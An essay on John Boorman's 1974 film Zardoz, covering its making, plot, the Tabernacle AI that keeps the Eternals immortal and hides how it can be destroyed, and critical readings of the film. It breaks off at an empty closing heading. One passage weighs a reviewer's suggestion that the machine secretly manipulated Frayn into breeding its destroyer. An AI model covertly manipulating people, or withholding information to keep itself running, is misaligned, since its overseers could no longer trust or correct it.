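# Zardoz (1974): John Boorman's film of immortals governed by an AI

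## The film, its making and its story

*Zardoz* is a 1974 science-fiction film by the British director John Boorman, who also wrote and produced it. It stars Sean Connery, who had recently given up playing James Bond. The story is set in 2293, in and around a closed community whose members cannot die. An artificial intelligence called the Tabernacle keeps them young, rebuilds their bodies after fatal accidents and upholds the rules they live under. The community collapses within weeks after an outsider gets in.

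Most people who have heard of the film know it for Connery's costume, a red loincloth with crossed ammunition belts and high boots. TCM's *Zardoz*, an essay from the American film channel, argues with some justice that critics have judged the costume more often than the film. Boorman had worked out his imaginary society in some detail, starting from real communities that he visited.

### Origins and production

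Boorman started in British television documentary and made his name in Hollywood with the crime film *Point Blank* (1967). He then wanted to film the legend of King Arthur. United Artists was not interested and offered him *The Lord of the Rings* instead, according to *Zardoz* (2026), an essay in the online science-fiction magazine Reactor. *The Box of Lost Tales* (Yusen, 2024) shows how far the planning went, citing Boorman's own tally of 66,810 men and 8,050 horses for the battle scenes, found in his papers at Indiana University. By the autumn of 1970 Boorman did not have the money. The entertainment site Gizmodo attributes this to a run of commercial setbacks at United Artists, which no longer had the money or the inclination by the time the script was ready. Boorman used much of the work in *Excalibur*, the Arthurian film he finally made in 1981.

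Boorman's next film, *Deliverance* (1972), follows four city men on a canoe trip that turns into a fight for survival. It cost about $2 million and earned $46 million, according to Flashbak's *From A to Zed*. Boorman, who by then had an idea of his own, turned down Warner Bros.' offer of *The Exorcist* because he did not want to film the torture of a child.

Mitchell (2024), in *ZARDOZ Speaks To You!*, a book on the making of the film, traces that idea to a run of vivid dreams that Boorman had at the end of 1971 and wrote down. In one, people lived forever in a secluded place. In another, a huge airship crossed the sky with a single man on board. No story connected the dreams, and the one he began to write was set close to the present. In it, a university lecturer takes an interest in a gifted student, she disappears into a hippie commune in northern California, and he goes from commune to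 commune looking for her.

To research the film, Boorman drove up the coast and visited some communes. He told *Sight and Sound* in 1974 that he had found them mostly "rather sterile". Communes held together where people had a basic need and shared practical work, but "the communes based on ideology collapsed at the slightest pressure", as Reactor quotes him. Mitchell adds that few lasted more than some years, and that someone always rose to the top, even when decisions were meant to be consensual. It is hard to tell how much of this is Boorman's observation and how much is Mitchell's own view of the period. The Vortex, the enclave in the finished film, still resembles a commune in many ways, with its group meditation and its votes on everything. But it cannot break up in the ordinary way, because nobody in it can die and a machine keeps it going.

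Boorman soon dropped the lecturer from the story. He moved the setting five years ahead, then past a war that only the communes survived, and then into a distant future. In the same *Sight and Sound* interview, he said he wanted to make a film about people hurtling into the future so fast that "our emotions are lagging behind." According to Mitchell, he had seen some evidence of this in Los Angeles, where people with every comfort consulted psychiatrists because they could no longer feel anything.

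In other accounts, Boorman starts from inequality. He saw the rich world living longer while most people grew poorer, and he wanted to follow that trend to the point where the rich had stopped dying. He then considered how such an elite would protect itself from everyone else. He lived in Ireland and thought the Catholic Church had controlled the population there more effectively than English soldiers had, so, in the account that Flashbak reprints, "my elite would invent a religion." His March 2024 preface to the novel of the film, Boorman (2024), *Zardoz*, gives the same origin and adds the question of why people have to die at all. The film includes all of these ideas, and critics have been able to choose which to emphasize.

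Boorman said in an interview with Thrift (2018), *John Boorman on Kubrick, Connery and the lost Lord of The Rings*, that nobody wanted the script, including Warner Bros., for whom he had just made a great deal of money. BFI's *Where to begin with John Boorman* instead describes a "blank cheque" after *Deliverance*. In Boorman's account, his agent, David Begelman, gave 20th Century Fox two hours to read the script and say yes or no. The Fox executive came out of the room with a shaking hand, and Begelman congratulated him before he could speak. The anecdote is polished, and Flashbak's version moves the scene from London to Ireland. The deal was a "negative pickup", which meant that Boorman had to borrow the money to make the film and the studio would pay him a fixed million dollars afterwards. He had very little money but almost complete freedom, because the studio had no right to approve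 anything during production.

Burt Reynolds, one of the stars of *Deliverance*, was to play the lead but dropped out because of illness. Connery, who had few offers after Bond, replaced him for $100,000, which left $900,000 for everything else. In the last weeks of preparation, Bill Stair, a collaborator from *Point Blank*, joined to help Boorman "rationalize the visions that threatened to engulf me," as Boorman puts it. Boorman shot the film between May and July 1973 at Ardmore Studios and in the Wicklow hills around his own house. Geoffrey Unsworth, who had worked on Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, photographed it.

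### The world of 2293

About three centuries before the story begins, as civilisation was failing, a wealthy and educated minority shut itself away with the art and learning of the past and left everyone else outside. This minority lives in Vortexes, country estates behind invisible force fields. There are several, but the film shows only one.

The estate's inhabitants, the Eternals, look young, wear very little, and settle its daily business by vote. They meditate instead of sleeping. The men have been impotent for hundreds of years, and there are no children. The Tabernacle, which exists inside a crystal, presides over all this and holds the Eternals' memories.

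Some of the immortals have coped badly with living forever. The community punishes dissent by ageing offenders one, five or ten years, depending on the offence. Repeat offenders become Renegades, and the worst cases live on in permanent senility because they cannot die. The Apathetics have committed no crime but have lost the will to do anything, and they stand about in a stupor while others look after them.

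The Brutals live short, mortal lives in the Outlands, outside the Vortex. An Eternal named Arthur Frayn manages them through a false god, Zardoz, a giant stone head that flies in to preach and hand out guns. The guns go to the Exterminators, a group of Brutals whose task was at first to keep down the numbers of the others. Later, as more Eternals sank into apathy or senility and fewer were left to work, the Vortex needed food from outside, and Zardoz ordered the Exterminators to make the Brutals grow grain. The Exterminators resented the change, and one of them says, "We were hunters. You made us into workers." Goldberg's (1974) *Zardoz*, a review in the film journal *Jump Cut*, cites this line as the explanation for their revolt.

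### The plot

The film opens with Frayn's head floating on a black background. He tells the audience that he has lived three hundred years and longs to die. Fox had Boorman add this prologue, hoping it would make the rest easier to follow. Then the stone head descends on the Exterminators, tells them that the gun is good and the penis is evil, spits out rifles and takes on grain. Zed (Connery), one of the Exterminators, has hidden in the grain. Once the head is in the air, he climbs out and shoots Frayn, who falls to the ground.

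The head carries Zed into the Vortex, where the Eternals overpower him with their psychic abilities. May, a scientist, wants to study him, but Consuella wants him killed at once because she fears what he will do to the community. May wins the vote on the matter, as RetroZap's *Zardoz speaks to you, His chosen ones* recounts. Zed then goes to work for Friend, a sardonic Eternal who shows him the Renegades and the Apathetics.

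May's tests and Zed's memories gradually reveal that Frayn bred Zed's line over generations to produce a man who would break into the Vortex. Frayn also got Zed to learn to read and led him to *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the source of the name Zardoz. Zed understood from the book that his god was a man behind a mask, and he came for revenge.

Friend also rebels. He refuses to join the communal meditation, shouting "I will not go to second level with you!", and the others immediately age him. Consuella leads a hunt for Zed, but May and Friend help him escape. May and her followers pass all the Eternals' knowledge into his mind, and in return he fathers children with them. Zed then confronts the Tabernacle and destroys it.

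The force field fails. The Exterminators ride in and shoot the Eternals, most of whom welcome it. Zed puts May on a horse, and she rides away with several of her followers to bear their children among the Brutals. Consuella, who had been hunting Zed, has fallen in love with him, and they settle in a cave. In the film's last minute, set to Beethoven's Seventh Symphony, they have a son, who grows up and leaves, and the parents age, die and turn to skeletons. Some handprints on the wall and Zed's revolver remain.

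### The novel and the reception

While editing the film, Boorman also turned the story into a novel with Stair's help. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, in its entry *Stair, Bill*, lists Stair as "design and story associate" on the film and co-author of the 1974 book. Repeater Books reissued the novel for the film's fiftieth anniversary. Later readings of the film often quote the novel, which calls for some care. By Boorman's own account, it follows the film very closely but "draws heavily on the earlier versions" of the script, so it is good evidence of what he had in mind but weaker evidence of what a 1974 audience could have gathered from the screen.

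That audience was small. Boorman puts the film's cost at a million dollars, other published figures go up to $1.57 million, and the distributor's share of ticket sales in the United States and Canada was about $1.8 million. Reviewers tended to like the film's look but lose patience with its ideas. Time's *Celtic Twilight* called it "visually bounteous" but found too many muddled ideas "left lying about like litter." In the *Spectator*, Hudson's *Over the rainbow* (1974) called it "both attractive and infuriating" and said Boorman was so absorbed in getting his community to work that the film was almost over before a viewer could understand it. The Harvard Crimson's *Looking Forward* was warmer, judging the film far more provocative than *Deliverance* and regretting that so few people were going to see it. Years later, Boorman said, "Most people didn't get it." The film gained a following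 after its release. Rosenbaum's *Zardoz* (1993) considered it probably Boorman's most underrated film, though "impossibly ambitious and pretentious", while others ranked it among the most enjoyably bad films ever made. Fox eventually telephoned Boorman to ask whether he would help restore it, because the studio was getting more enquiries every year.

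## How the Tabernacle keeps the Vortex unchanged, and how it is destroyed

The Tabernacle keeps the Eternals alive, stores what they know, answers their questions and connects their minds when they meditate or vote. The Eternals still judge one another, and they rely on Brutal labour for part of their food. By 2293 nearly all of this is going wrong, but the community continues because its founders made sure nobody inside would know how to switch the Tabernacle off.

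### Death and rebuilding

Each Eternal has a crystal in the brain. According to a 2010 essay on the film on the blog Desdemona Despair, the crystal records everything its owner experiences and sends it to the Tabernacle, which rebuilds anyone who dies. Galluzzo, in *Against the Vortex*, a book on the film and the degrowth politics of the 1970s, adds that the Tabernacle grows the new body from a stored genetic code and loads the old mind into it. When Zed asks Friend what stops him from killing himself, Friend says he does it now and again, "but the Eternal Tabernacle simply rebuilds me."

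Boorman's novel shows more of the process. Zed lies paralysed in an underground room while May and Consuella search his memory, and he can see damaged bodies behind the glassy walls, one with a membrane over the stump of a leg. More bodies arrive in the stone head, and workers unload three from Vortex Eight and four from Vortex Five while chatting about a rockfall in a quarry, a bad liver and a short-sighted left eye. These deliveries seem to explain why Zardoz flies around with a load of naked, motionless people, which the reviewer at the film blog Against the 70s (2022) could not work out.

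The Tabernacle reports that Frayn has died and that his reconstruction has begun. He is already growing back as a tiny foetus behind the glass. The process starts without an order, and nobody asks whether Frayn, who longs to die, wants to return.

The same scene in the novel shows a weakness in the recording system. Frayn's crystal stopped transmitting three days earlier, but the Tabernacle mentions this only when the women ask. They watch his last memory, the fall through the clouds, and then order the recording to run backwards to find out how he fell. The Tabernacle stops the playback because it may show the accident but needs the consent of the person concerned to show any other memory. Zed, who is lying in front of the women, shot Frayn just before the fall, so the privacy rule prevents the Eternals from seeing the killing.

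### Answers on request

The Eternals speak to the Tabernacle through crystal rings. In the novel, Zed picks up a ring in Frayn's house, and it answers him although he is a stranger. He holds a plant next to it and asks what it is and what it is for. The voice says it is a flower and that it is decorative. He has barely eaten for days, so he asks for meat, and a picture of meat appears in the air. The ring also handles trade between the Vortexes, listing soap, leather, salt, barley and oats so that one community's surplus can go to another that needs it.

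The Tabernacle can analyse almost anything, but the Eternals have little left that they want to know. Friend, sitting in a storeroom full of objects from the old world, has it analyse "design growth across all makes of car." Kali Wallace notes in her Reactor essay that the result frustrates him, but he does nothing about it. He doesn't study the cars himself, try to repair anything, or even seem interested. Nothing in the scene suggests the Tabernacle would stop him. He has got used to having it do the work, even on a question he doesn't care about.

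The Eternals were once more ambitious. In dialogue that the French film site Choisir un film reproduces, Friend says that his generation worked on the unsolved mysteries of the universe, with infinite time and the Tabernacle's help, but failed because "our minds were not up to it." Apparently the Tabernacle could not solve them alone either, or nobody considered having it work on them alone.

### Meditation, votes and ageing

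In a line quoted on the site Movie Mistakes, the Tabernacle explains that people needed sleep only while their waking and unconscious lives were separate. The Eternals have achieved "total consciousness", so communal meditation, or Second Level, has replaced sleep. Meditating together makes it hard to keep a bad mood private. Wallace notes that having a "negative aura" during meditation is a crime, so an Eternal can break the law without doing anything.

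The other Eternals act as the court. They try one Eternal, George Saden, by poll, and he tells them that he hates them all, "Especially me." *Zardoz story*, an entry in Theme Ontology's catalogue of themes in fiction, classes the arrangement as direct democracy by telepathy through crystals. A programme note from the Melbourne film festival, MIFF, describes it less favourably as "consensus among complacent intellectuals."

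In remarks reprinted in the Spanish edition of the novel, Boorman said that the Eternals had achieved government by consensus through computers, and that he really believed this would be possible in the near future, as a kind of super-advanced voting system. Voters in the novel express their views in gestures and words, not just a yes or a no, which may make it easier to reach agreement. This does little for anyone who disagrees with the whole arrangement, because there is nowhere else to go.

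It isn't clear whether the Eternals or the Tabernacle carries out the ageing. The Eternals turn their psychic powers on Friend, and when Zed next finds him, one side of his body is already old. The Tabernacle controls the Eternals' bodies, so it probably ages them, but the Eternals decide who deserves it. The penalty is flawed as a deterrent because it takes away youth and health, which are most of what makes living forever bearable, and leaves the offender alive with the same grievance.

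### The wall and the grain

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the force field around the Vortex impenetrable, and in the novel one of Zed's captors tells him that the stone head is the only way in. The Eternals prefer not to think about what lies outside. They gave Frayn the job of controlling the Outlands because nobody else wanted it, and when May puts Zed's memories on a screen, the community sees the Outlands for the first time in years. The killing excites some of them. Consuella wants the screen turned off because she thinks the pictures will contaminate them. She says that she has always voted against forced labour, and May replies that Consuella still eats the bread it produces.

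The switch from culling the Brutals to farming with them annoyed the Exterminators and made Zed begin to doubt his god, Zardoz. In the novel, Zardoz hands out seed that can grow in poisoned soil and tells his followers to capture people alive with nets and ropes, keeping only a few for ritual killing. "We ate meat!" Zed protests when May questions him, according to Choisir un film. Zardoz had taught him that killing purified the earth, and he could see no sense in the god now wanting bread.

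The grain shipments also let Zed get through the force field. Boorman compared the Vortex to a self-sufficient, self-regenerating spaceship, but by 2293 its inhabitants depend on grain from people they have been killing for generations.

### The secret of the Tabernacle

Accounts differ on how the founders protected the Tabernacle. Wallace writes only that they made it indestructible. According to Against the 70s, they told it never to reveal how it could be destroyed. The novel, which opens with the founding speech, is more specific. An old man announces that the founders are shutting themselves into their place of learning and that death is forbidden. He then orders the Tabernacle to erase all their memories of how they built it, so that they can never destroy it, even if they one day beg for death.

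In this version the founders rely on forgetting. The order removes knowledge from the people who have it, and the speech contains no ban on answering questions. But the machine must also have withheld the secret, or any Eternal could have recovered it by asking a ring, so Against the 70s may well describe the other half of the same arrangement. I would not rely on the word "indestructible", though.

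 The Tabernacle can be destroyed by anyone who understands it, and the founders' precaution was to leave nobody in the Vortex who did.

The speech also shows that the founders foresaw the danger. The old man expects that people may one day want to die, and he decides in advance to deny them the choice. Galluzzo recounts that Zed later meets the architect of the Tabernacle, now a senile Renegade, who explains that he wanted to preserve civilisation through a planetary catastrophe, much as Noah did, and that he regrets it. Friend says the founders were the best scientists in the world but middle-aged, "too conditioned to mortality", and that they went renegade. The architect now wants the death he ruled out, but he can't help anyone undo his work because he had the knowledge removed from his own memory.

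### What is left to the Eternals

On this evidence, the Tabernacle decides little. The Eternals vote on forced labour, on punishments and on whether to let Zed live, and May wins him three weeks. In the novel, May had asked them to allow new births, and they refused. Consuella defends the refusal by arguing that the community is perfectly stable because nobody dies, and she warns that Zed will upset a delicate balance. The Tabernacle takes no part in the argument, even though Zed threatens it. It follows standing orders to rebuild the dead, guard private memories and keep the secret.

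The Eternals mostly enforce consensus themselves, so Galluzzo's phrase "Tabernacle-enforced" slightly overstates the machine's role. But they can vote only on matters that the founders left open, such as whether to allow children, which a majority could have done at any time. The founders did not leave death open to a vote, so even a unanimous decision could not have let an Eternal die.

### The decay

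Friend shows Zed the Renegades and calls it "immortality at work." They live together in evening dress, in a building that resembles an interwar English ballroom, "condemned to an eternity of senility." They include both rebels and founders.

The Apathetics are harder to explain, because nobody sentenced them to their condition. Friend describes it as a disease spreading through all the Vortexes, according to Desdemona Despair, and The Harvard Crimson's reviewer in 1974 called it a recent epidemic. The Tabernacle can replace a whole body, but it has found no treatment for their apathy. Reflections on Film and Television (2024), a film blog, attributes the condition to a lack of physical stimulation and an unchanging routine. The film offers some support for this, since the Apathetics revive and paw at Zed lustfully when they touch the sweat on his body.

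The Eternals' researchers have also failed to explain the men's impotence. Consuella lectures the community on the subject, using Zed as a specimen. She says they understand the physical process but not the link between stimulus and response, which seems connected to violence and fear. Sexuality probably declined, she says, because nobody needed to procreate, and she considers it no great loss. She tries to show that Zed's arousal is a mere animal reflex, but fails when he controls it and makes plain that she is the cause.

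Space travel might have given the Eternals something new. Friend tells Zed that the technology around them was for reaching distant stars. When Zed asks whether the Eternals went, Friend says, "Yes. Another dead end." In Galluzzo's account, the Tabernacle developed the technology behind the flying heads for this programme, and the Eternals kept the Brutals as breeding stock for colonies until the project collapsed. The flying head that serves as the god of the Outlands is left over from the programme.

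These failures make each other worse. Because no one is born in the Vortex, no one replaces an Eternal who stops working. Rebuilding that Eternal doesn't help, since the Tabernacle restores the same person with the same memories. The number of active Eternals can only fall, and as it falls, the need for Brutal labour rises.

### Frayn's plan

Frayn could act freely in the Outlands, and he set out to breed someone there who could do what the Eternals could not. Zardoz preached against procreation but allowed his chosen Exterminators to have children. In the novel, they select captured women for strength and other traits that Zardoz specifies. May recognises selective breeding when she sees Zed's memories, and Consuella remarks that Frayn never raised it in the Vortex and that it is a highly punishable offence. By then the programme has run for generations. In the novel, it has produced at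 least four exceptional men, Zed and three other warlords, who recognise one another as mental equals.

Boorman had Merlin in mind, the wizard behind King Arthur. Mitchell quotes Boorman as saying that Merlin was "unable to achieve anything himself" and had to work through other people. Frayn has to do the same, because the Tabernacle holds his memories and rebuilds him whenever he dies, and he knows no more than the other immortals about how to destroy it.

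Near the end, Frayn claims the credit, telling Zed, "I bred you! I led you!" Zed answers that he has seen the force that put the idea in Frayn's head, telling him, "You are bred and led yourself." The reviewer at Against the 70s takes the crystal to be hinting that it manipulated Frayn. If so, the Tabernacle arranged its own destruction and was doing much more than following orders. Boorman's remarks in the Spanish edition suggest that the force could instead be nature, because he calls Zed nature's counterattack on everything the Vortex stands for. Zed's reply fits both readings. The evidence that the Tabernacle schemed is thin, however, because it does nothing else in the known dialogue to help Frayn.

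### Renewal or an end

May works out from Zed's memories what Frayn and Friend are planning. Consuella catches her with Zed and threatens to have her aged fifty years. The community splits, with Consuella's side wanting to save the Vortex by killing Zed, May wanting to save it by having children with him, and Friend wanting it destroyed.

Desdemona Despair quotes an exchange in which May pleads, "Don't destroy the Vortex! Let us renew it." She says a better breed could prosper there, given time. Friend replies, "Time? Wasn't eternity enough?"

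May has a reasonable case. Children would be the Vortex's first new people in centuries, Zed could father them where the Eternal men could not, and another vote could reverse the one that prevented births. But the Vortex had already tried a new generation, Friend's own. According to Friend, the founders blamed only their age for their failure to adapt, yet their children, who had known no other life, also became bored, apathetic or renegade. May would have to show that Zed's descendants would cope better with living forever, and her only evidence is his genes. Her plan also leaves the Tabernacle running, so if she were wrong, her children would have no way out of immortality either.

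May goes ahead anyway. The Eternals pass their knowledge to Zed through touch, which the film shows by projecting images of art onto the actors' bodies. That knowledge equips him to attack the Tabernacle, so May's attempt to renew the Vortex makes its destruction possible.

It is a little puzzling that the Eternals could give Zed the Tabernacle's secret if the Tabernacle had erased it from their memories. The likeliest explanation is that the founders erased only the memory of how they built the machine and left the knowledge of the underlying science intact. That knowledge was scattered among many tired Eternals. Zed receives all of it at once and, with the intelligence Frayn spent generations breeding for, can work out the rest.

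### Inside the crystal

Zed's last confrontation takes place inside the crystal, or inside his mind while it is in contact with the crystal. "You have penetrated me," the Tabernacle tells him. "There is no escape." It invites him into its centre, where he finds himself among mirrors and reflections. Galluzzo compares the shootout that follows to the end of Orson Welles's *The Lady from Shanghai* (1947), where the characters fire at one another's reflections in a hall of mirrors. The film never explains how bullets can damage a computer from within. The Against the 70s review says it is very easy to take the whole scene for a dream, and that Boorman may have overestimated how clear it was.

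The Tabernacle's crystal serves all the smaller ones, so its destruction ends the rebuilding, the shared meditation and the force field together. The founders had made every protection depend on one machine and had no backup.

After leading the hunt for Zed, Consuella admits to him that she has destroyed what she "set out to defend." May gets part of what she wanted, though not in the Vortex. In a passage of the novel that Galluzzo quotes, everything good that the Eternals had stored will now flow back to "the places from which it had been stolen." Her women have studied for two hundred years, but they face a hard winter and then childbirth, and the Tabernacle can no longer rebuild them if they die.

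## What critics have made of the immortals and their machine

Most critics who take the Vortex seriously think it deserves to fall, but they disagree about why. The American Marxist literary critic Fredric Jameson gave one of the most thorough early answers. In *History and the death wish*, Jameson (1974) first asks whether *Zardoz* means anything, then finds two philosophical points in it, which he thinks need not be related. They are that religion is a deception that priests and oppressors maintain, and that people need death to live a properly human life.

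### The false god

Jameson traces the attack on religion to the Enlightenment, when writers such as Voltaire treated the Church as an enemy of reason. On this view, Zed's shooting of Frayn at first looks like an ignorant man's blood lust but gradually comes to look like an act of liberation. Jameson approved of the attack, but he suspected that Americans, with their mild and tolerant churches, would hardly feel its force. He thought it mattered far more in countries like Ireland, which had got rid of foreign rulers but still obeyed the clergy. Boorman said much the same.

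The film supports this up to a point. The god Zardoz is a fraud that serves the Eternals. But Jameson attributes Zed's awakening to "a chance reading" of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, when Frayn, the man behind the god, had arranged for Zed to find the book because he wanted him to lose his faith. Religion is still a tool of the rulers in this story, but at first Zed's disbelief is too.

### A utopia condemned in advance

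Jameson was more suspicious of the claim that people need death. He granted that it had respectable precursors, among them the philosopher Martin Heidegger, but he also saw in it the writer Robert Ardrey's theory that humans are killers by instinct. His main complaint was that Boorman "judged his Utopia from the outset and condemned it to destruction", so the film never develops a real tension between the demands of life and the consequences of perfection.

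Jameson went further, taking it as "axiomatic" that people who reject utopia, whatever reason they give, are really rejecting socialism. He argued that stories about utopias gone wrong teach audiences to blame injustice on a defective human nature instead of blaming history and looking for something better.

Jameson's complaint about the film is mostly fair. Frayn's prologue settles the matter before the story starts. The prologue was Fox's idea, but Friend's tour of the Renegades and Apathetics has much the same effect. However, Jameson passes over May, whose quarrel with Friend is the only place where anyone defends the utopia with an argument.

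The claim that the Vortex represents socialism is harder to accept. The Eternals vote on everything and share the chores, but a wealthy minority founded the Vortex by shutting everyone else out, which makes it an odd stand-in for a classless society. The Harvard Crimson's reviewer, also writing in 1974, recalled Marx's view that all schemes of the future must be reactionary and thought "conservative" was a fairer word for this film, because it extrapolates from the present.

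### The Vortex as affluent America

Jameson himself offered a second, opposing reading, in which the immortals are Americans. The service economy has freed them from hard labour, and cosmetics and comfort keep death out of sight. Their leisure depends on wealth extracted from poor populations abroad through mercenaries, superstition and enforced ignorance. When the barbarians break in, the rich rejoin the rest of humanity in a shorter but more authentic life.

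Boorman said he began from the widening gap between rich and poor, and May's reminder to Consuella that she eats the bread comes close to stating that theme. Britt's fiftieth-anniversary essay, *The Sci-Fi Dystopia Where Sean Connery Wears a Diaper Is Surprisingly Thoughtful*, builds on that exchange. Britt argues that the Exterminators' violence is both despicable and useful to the elite, which has turned male aggression into a weapon and can then look down on the men it uses.

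The plot poses a problem for this reading, because the Eternals turned to forced farming only after many of them had stopped working. Exploitation on the American model is therefore a late symptom of the Vortex's decline and can't have started it. Galluzzo partly answers this by reading the founding itself as a theft. In the novel, the Vortex's presence makes its surroundings poorer, and he connects this with the theory that rich regions run their technology on resources taken from poor ones.

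The ending is also hard to read as the liberation of the poor, because it is the Exterminators who storm the Vortex, and the Brutals who grow the grain never do. Reflections on Film and Television calls the attack a populist revolt against a higher class, which is partly true, but the rebels are the old regime's police, and they objected to farming more than to killing.

Jameson said that nothing in the film dictates his American reading, and that viewers could just as well go home believing that an impulse to kill is at the centre of human life. He blamed this on *Zardoz* being a fable, a form he thought let Boorman avoid the honest speculation about history that plain science fiction would have required. Britt also denies that the film has a single moral, but he doesn't mind because he thinks its purpose is to provoke.

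### Women in charge

Jameson noted in passing that impotence is the film's punishment for men who try to build a perfect society. The film scholar Marsha Kinder gave more weight to the sexual politics. In a passage that Galluzzo quotes, she points to the moment when Friend rebels and shouts, "The Vortex is an obscenity, I hate all women." Kinder writes that the audience then realises that the women seem to be in control and that the Vortex is an image of female sexuality. Galluzzo takes her to mean that this misogyny undercuts the film's criticism of technological utopias. On that reading, the main problem with the Vortex would be that women run it, and the machine and the immortality would hardly matter.

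Consuella's story supports Kinder's reading. She tells the community that women are no longer victims of an act that "so debased women and betrayed men". Desdemona Despair calls this speech a radical feminist rationalization. Zed then embarrasses her publicly, and she ends up with him in a cave. Goldberg was blunter than Kinder about the ending. She thought that May rides away to repent of her intellect and become a breeder, that the last scene idealises the patriarchal family, and that the whole film is an attempt to build a labyrinth around "a crumbling male supremacist ideology."

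Galluzzo disagrees. He points out that Friend's rebellion ends with him begging for death, while May and her women leave to found a new community that keeps only the women's leadership from the old one. Zed has no place in it once he has fathered the children. Galluzzo even reads the family in the cave as a dead end, because the son walks out and the parents turn to bones. This is a good reading of the novel, which follows the women's thoughts and prospects. But Kinder and Goldberg are more convincing about the film, where the women ride out of the frame and don't reappear, while Beethoven plays over Zed and Consuella.

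It is also doubtful how much power the women ever had. Consuella and May lead the debates, but in the novel an old man declares the ban on death, and the Tabernacle's architect is also a man, so the women are arguing over what those men left undecided.

### Limits

Galluzzo supports degrowth, the idea that rich societies should deliberately produce and consume less, and he thinks American capitalism and Soviet socialism both refused to accept any natural limit. The Eternals take that refusal to its extreme by abolishing death. Sothis Medias' *Zardoz, Critical Aquarians and Degrowth Utopias* (2025), a sympathetic review of his book, quotes his claim that the film "challenges us to think utopia and limits together", and adds that death, as the ultimate limit, makes the rest of life more precious.

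Galluzzo anticipates the objection that if people may have clean water and antibiotics, any line drawn before freezing the dead or merging with a machine seems arbitrary. He replies that drawing such lines is what human judgement is for, and he borrows a test from the social critic Ivan Illich, who asked whether a technology serves human ends. He also draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea that every birth brings someone into the world who can start something new. When people in the Vortex stopped dying, they also stopped having children, so no new people arrive with ideas of their own.

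Carroll (2023), in *Twilight of the Floating Idol*, a review of the book, thinks the film fits the book's argument less well. Carroll sees little in the Vortex of the restless change that people associate with modern progress. It has a computer, but its inhabitants practise handicrafts. Zed does impose a limit by bringing death, but he could equally represent limitlessness, since he breaks open a closed and balanced world and sends the survivors out to a frontier.

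Carroll is right that the Vortex already resembles a society without growth, since its population is fixed, it does not expand and its space programme is finished. Galluzzo's argument is much stronger on death than on production. The Eternals also want limits for other people. Carroll approves of Galluzzo's link between the massacres in the Outlands and the population fears of the time, when Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) persuaded many readers that poor countries were having too many children. Supporting limits therefore does not prevent a society like the Vortex. Galluzzo's argument requires people to limit themselves, as he says, but in the film only May's small band comes close to doing so.

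### The comparison with longtermists

Galluzzo also compares the Vortex's founders to present-day longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the far future. The Vortex's founders built their order to carry civilisation through a catastrophe, "at least for a certain sort of human being", and this motive reminds him of longtermist talk about existential threats. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023), a hostile account, describes the movement as an outgrowth of effective altruism, the philanthropic programme that the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded.

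The founders' motives resemble those of longtermists only superficially. Longtermists mostly argue from the enormous number of people who may yet be born, but the Vortex has no births, and its founders planned to go on living themselves. Longtermists have also warned against arrangements like this one. MacAskill devotes a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to value lock-in, the danger that one set of values takes control and becomes very hard to change. Galluzzo could answer that people sometimes build what they warn against, and that the founders had foreseen the danger too. Still, a longtermist who took MacAskill's chapter seriously would have objected to the Tabernacle from the start.

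### Whether endless life must become unbearable

Galluzzo and Boorman both assume that people who cannot die will sooner or later want to. Philosophers have argued about this for half a century. The best-known argument for it is Bernard Williams's essay *The Makropulos Case*, published in 1973, the year Boorman shot *Zardoz*. The best-known reply is John Martin Fischer's. Neither is about the film, but both help test its premise.

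Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos has drunk an elixir of life and is 342 years old. Everything bores her, so she refuses another dose and dies. Frayn is much like her. Williams explained Makropulos's state by separating two sorts of desire. Some desires are conditional on being alive anyway, like wanting food or a painkiller. Others give a person a reason to go on living, such as a book to write or a child to bring up, and he called these categorical. He thought that anyone with a definite character would eventually use up everything that could matter to someone of that character, and have no categorical desires left.

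Fischer (1994), in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad*, answered that a sufficiently varied mix of experiences, sensibly spread out, need not become boring. Some pleasures wear out, but people return to repeatable ones, such as good food, music or sex, all their lives. Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, added projects focused on things outside oneself, such as curing diseases, which keep changing, or reading novels, which people keep writing. They suspected that pessimists picture life as a library with a large but finite stock of books, which an immortal would eventually finish. Fischer has since argued that the way Williams framed the question biased the debate.

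The Vortex is very nearly that library. Its stock of art and learning is closed, with no children or strangers to add to it, and the Eternals have no sex and hardly any diseases left to cure. Boorman has removed most of what Fischer relies on, so the Eternals' misery is weak evidence of what immortality would be like in a world that was still changing.

Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer also consider people who still care about things but never get round to them because there will always be time. They think this needn't trouble people who have merely stopped ageing, since an accident could still kill them. They quote one estimate that such people would live 5,775 years on average. The Tabernacle rebuilds the Eternals after any accident, so they are closer to what the two philosophers call true immortality, where the worry is more serious. Even a true immortal has only one chance to see some things,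 such as a child's first steps, but the Vortex has no children.

May is still a problem for Williams, because his claim was about everyone. She has lived in the same closed place as the others, yet she still has her research, wants children and argues for the future. Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer concede only that Williams may be right about some people. Their version fits the film better, since May and the Apathetics are at opposite extremes.

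### The machine

Unlike Elina Makropulos, who could refuse the elixir, Friend cannot refuse to be rebuilt. Wallace therefore puts much of the blame on the founders' "wholly boneheaded decision" to entrust their lives to an artificial intelligence, and on their making it indestructible afterwards. She calls the result a prison and insists that "there was no way to do it right."

The film doesn't provide enough evidence for this claim. Apathy has reached all of the several Vortexes, but nothing suggests that any of them tried different rules, such as letting tired Eternals die and letting May have children. Wallace's best evidence is Friend's generation, who grew up inside a Vortex and did no better than their parents, but they had no way out either.

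In her last sentence she makes a different criticism, that a few powerful people cannot solve civilisation's problems by playing god with everyone else's lives. This would apply even without a computer, because mortal aristocrats could also have flown the stone head and handed out the guns.

Critics seem to have given the Tabernacle more importance over time. Jameson barely considers it in 1974, and the only computer he discusses is the one in *2001*. In his American reading, he traces the cause to a class living off other people's labour and deaths. Galluzzo, in 2023, puts the refusal of death first and treats the machine as the means to it. Wallace, in 2026, starts with the machine and ends with the powerful few. Class rule explains what happens to the Brutals well, but it doesn't explain why people with every comfort want to die. Immortality only partly explains that wish, because bored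 Eternals who were free to die would not have needed Zed.

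## The Vortex compared with the theory of value lock-in

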